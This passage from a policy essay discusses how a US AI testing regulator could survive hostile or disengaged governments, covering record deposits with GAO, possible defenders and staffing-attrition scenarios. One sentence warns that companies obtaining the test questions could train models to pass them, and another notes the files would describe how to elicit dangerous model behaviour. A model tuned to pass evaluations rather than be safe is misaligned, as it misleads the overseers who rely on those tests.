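A successor would also need the regulator's test methods, software, results, incident reports, and notes on what had failed. The regulator could deposit copies every three months with GAO, which works for Congress, and share less sensitive ones with an ally. Once a year, an outside team could try to repeat an old assessment using only the deposited files. If the team could not, the files would be missing something that only the testers knew.

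Preserving the regulator's tests and the notes on how to build them is probably the cheapest measure and the one most likely to survive repeal. It carries a security risk because the files would describe how to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Companies that obtained the test questions could also train their models to pass. The methods would become outdated quickly, so a successor agency opened two years later might find the notes more useful than the tests.

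### Who would defend the regulator

All these provisions depend on someone noticing a breach and objecting.

AI companies have the most money and know the regulator's work best. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support, ABC News reports. Companies can use a government test to reassure customers, and they may prefer a competent regulator to unpredictable intervention from the White House. But they would mostly defend tests and uniform rules. A company losing money every month because of a pause would probably welcome a president who promised to end it, and might not object if that president also dismissed the regulator's staff.

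Insurers could be steadier allies of the regulator if they covered harm from AI. They would need test results and incident reports to set premiums, and would notice within weeks if the regulator stopped supplying them. So far this is mostly a hope. Insurers could buy tests from private evaluators instead, or refuse to cover AI at all.

The military might defend the regulator's testing laboratory but oppose its other powers. It needs to know whether the models it buys are reliable and what foreign models can do, and it has influence with both parties. But it also wants fewer limits on its own use of models. Asterisk describes how the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, partly by trying to label the company a supply-chain risk.

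The public would lose the most in a disaster but is the least likely to notice a missed test. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening event might bring sudden interest in strengthening the testing centre. Until then, state governments may be a regulator's most useful defenders, because they have lawyers, standing budgets and elected leaders from both parties. All 21 states that sued in Rhode Island had something to lose, and giving states a service they use would win the support of more of them than any general appeal about safety.

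### A hostile president and a divided Congress

Suppose the regulator is three years old and has 600 staff, with 300 hired in the first year, 200 in the second and 100 in the third. New hires serve one year of probation, and dismissing them during it requires documented reasons. The regulator also has a statute with specific duties, a multi-year budget and copies of its records stored elsewhere. A president who campaigned against it takes office, while each party controls one chamber of Congress.

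The president can appoint a new head on the first day, who can stop bringing cases, rewrite guidance and, if the law allows it, lift the pause. Protection against dismissal matters most here. Only 100 recruits are exposed, compared with 500 under the later hiring schedule and two-year probation. Dismissing even those 100 requires individual findings. To remove the rest, the head would need layoffs that the statute forbids or a court could examine.

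Congress cannot easily repeal the law, because one chamber would refuse. The same split between the chambers makes it harder to renew the regulator's funding when the multi-year appropriation ends, although Congress often settles such disputes by extending existing funding. The most likely result is a regulator that tests models competently but enforces little. It would still have its staff when the next president took office, which is most of what the package is meant to achieve.

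### A unified hostile government

If the same president's party also controls both chambers, the package mainly delays a reversal. Repeal would still usually need 60 votes in the Senate, but a budget bill can change some kinds of funding with a simple majority, as Congress did when it lowered the CFPB's cap. Automatic fees and transfers are most exposed to this, whereas yearly spending bills normally need 60 votes. Funding that protects the regulator from a divided Congress may therefore be easier for a united Congress to cut than yearly appropriations. Using both fees and appropriations would make it harder to remove all the funding at once.

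A majority with enough votes could also pass a single law that ends the staffing floor, bars states from regulating AI and closes the regulator. The duties the regulator shared with states would then disappear too. That would leave the British institute, the private evaluators, the deposited records and several hundred people who know how to test models.

Such a government might not go that far. In 2026, Congress refused many of Trump's deepest cuts even though his party controlled both chambers. The regulator's chances would depend less on its statute than on whether a few members of the majority had constituents who used its work.

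### A friendly government that loses interest

In the third case, no one sets out to harm the regulator. The president approves of it, but the pause has ended, no disaster has happened and other problems seem more urgent. Its head leaves and the post stays empty, while its salaries fall further behind those at AI companies.

If 15 percent of the 600 staff left each year and the government replaced none of them, the regulator would have 510 people after one year, 434 after two, 369 after three and 313 after four. Rules against dismissal would not prevent this decline, because no one would be dismissed. Staffing would fall below a fixed minimum of 400 in the third year, but probably none of the regulator's supporters would want to sue a friendly administration over the breach.

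Automatic funding and mandatory oversight help more here. Fees would keep coming in without a vote in Congress. Missed deadlines and regular staffing reports would show the decline early, and a review would require Congress to discuss it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that GAO assess the enlarged centre after three years, about when staff would fall below 400 on these figures.

If a frightening event then revived interest, the government would probably try to rebuild quickly. Growing from 313 people back to 600 in one year would leave nearly half the staff on probation again.
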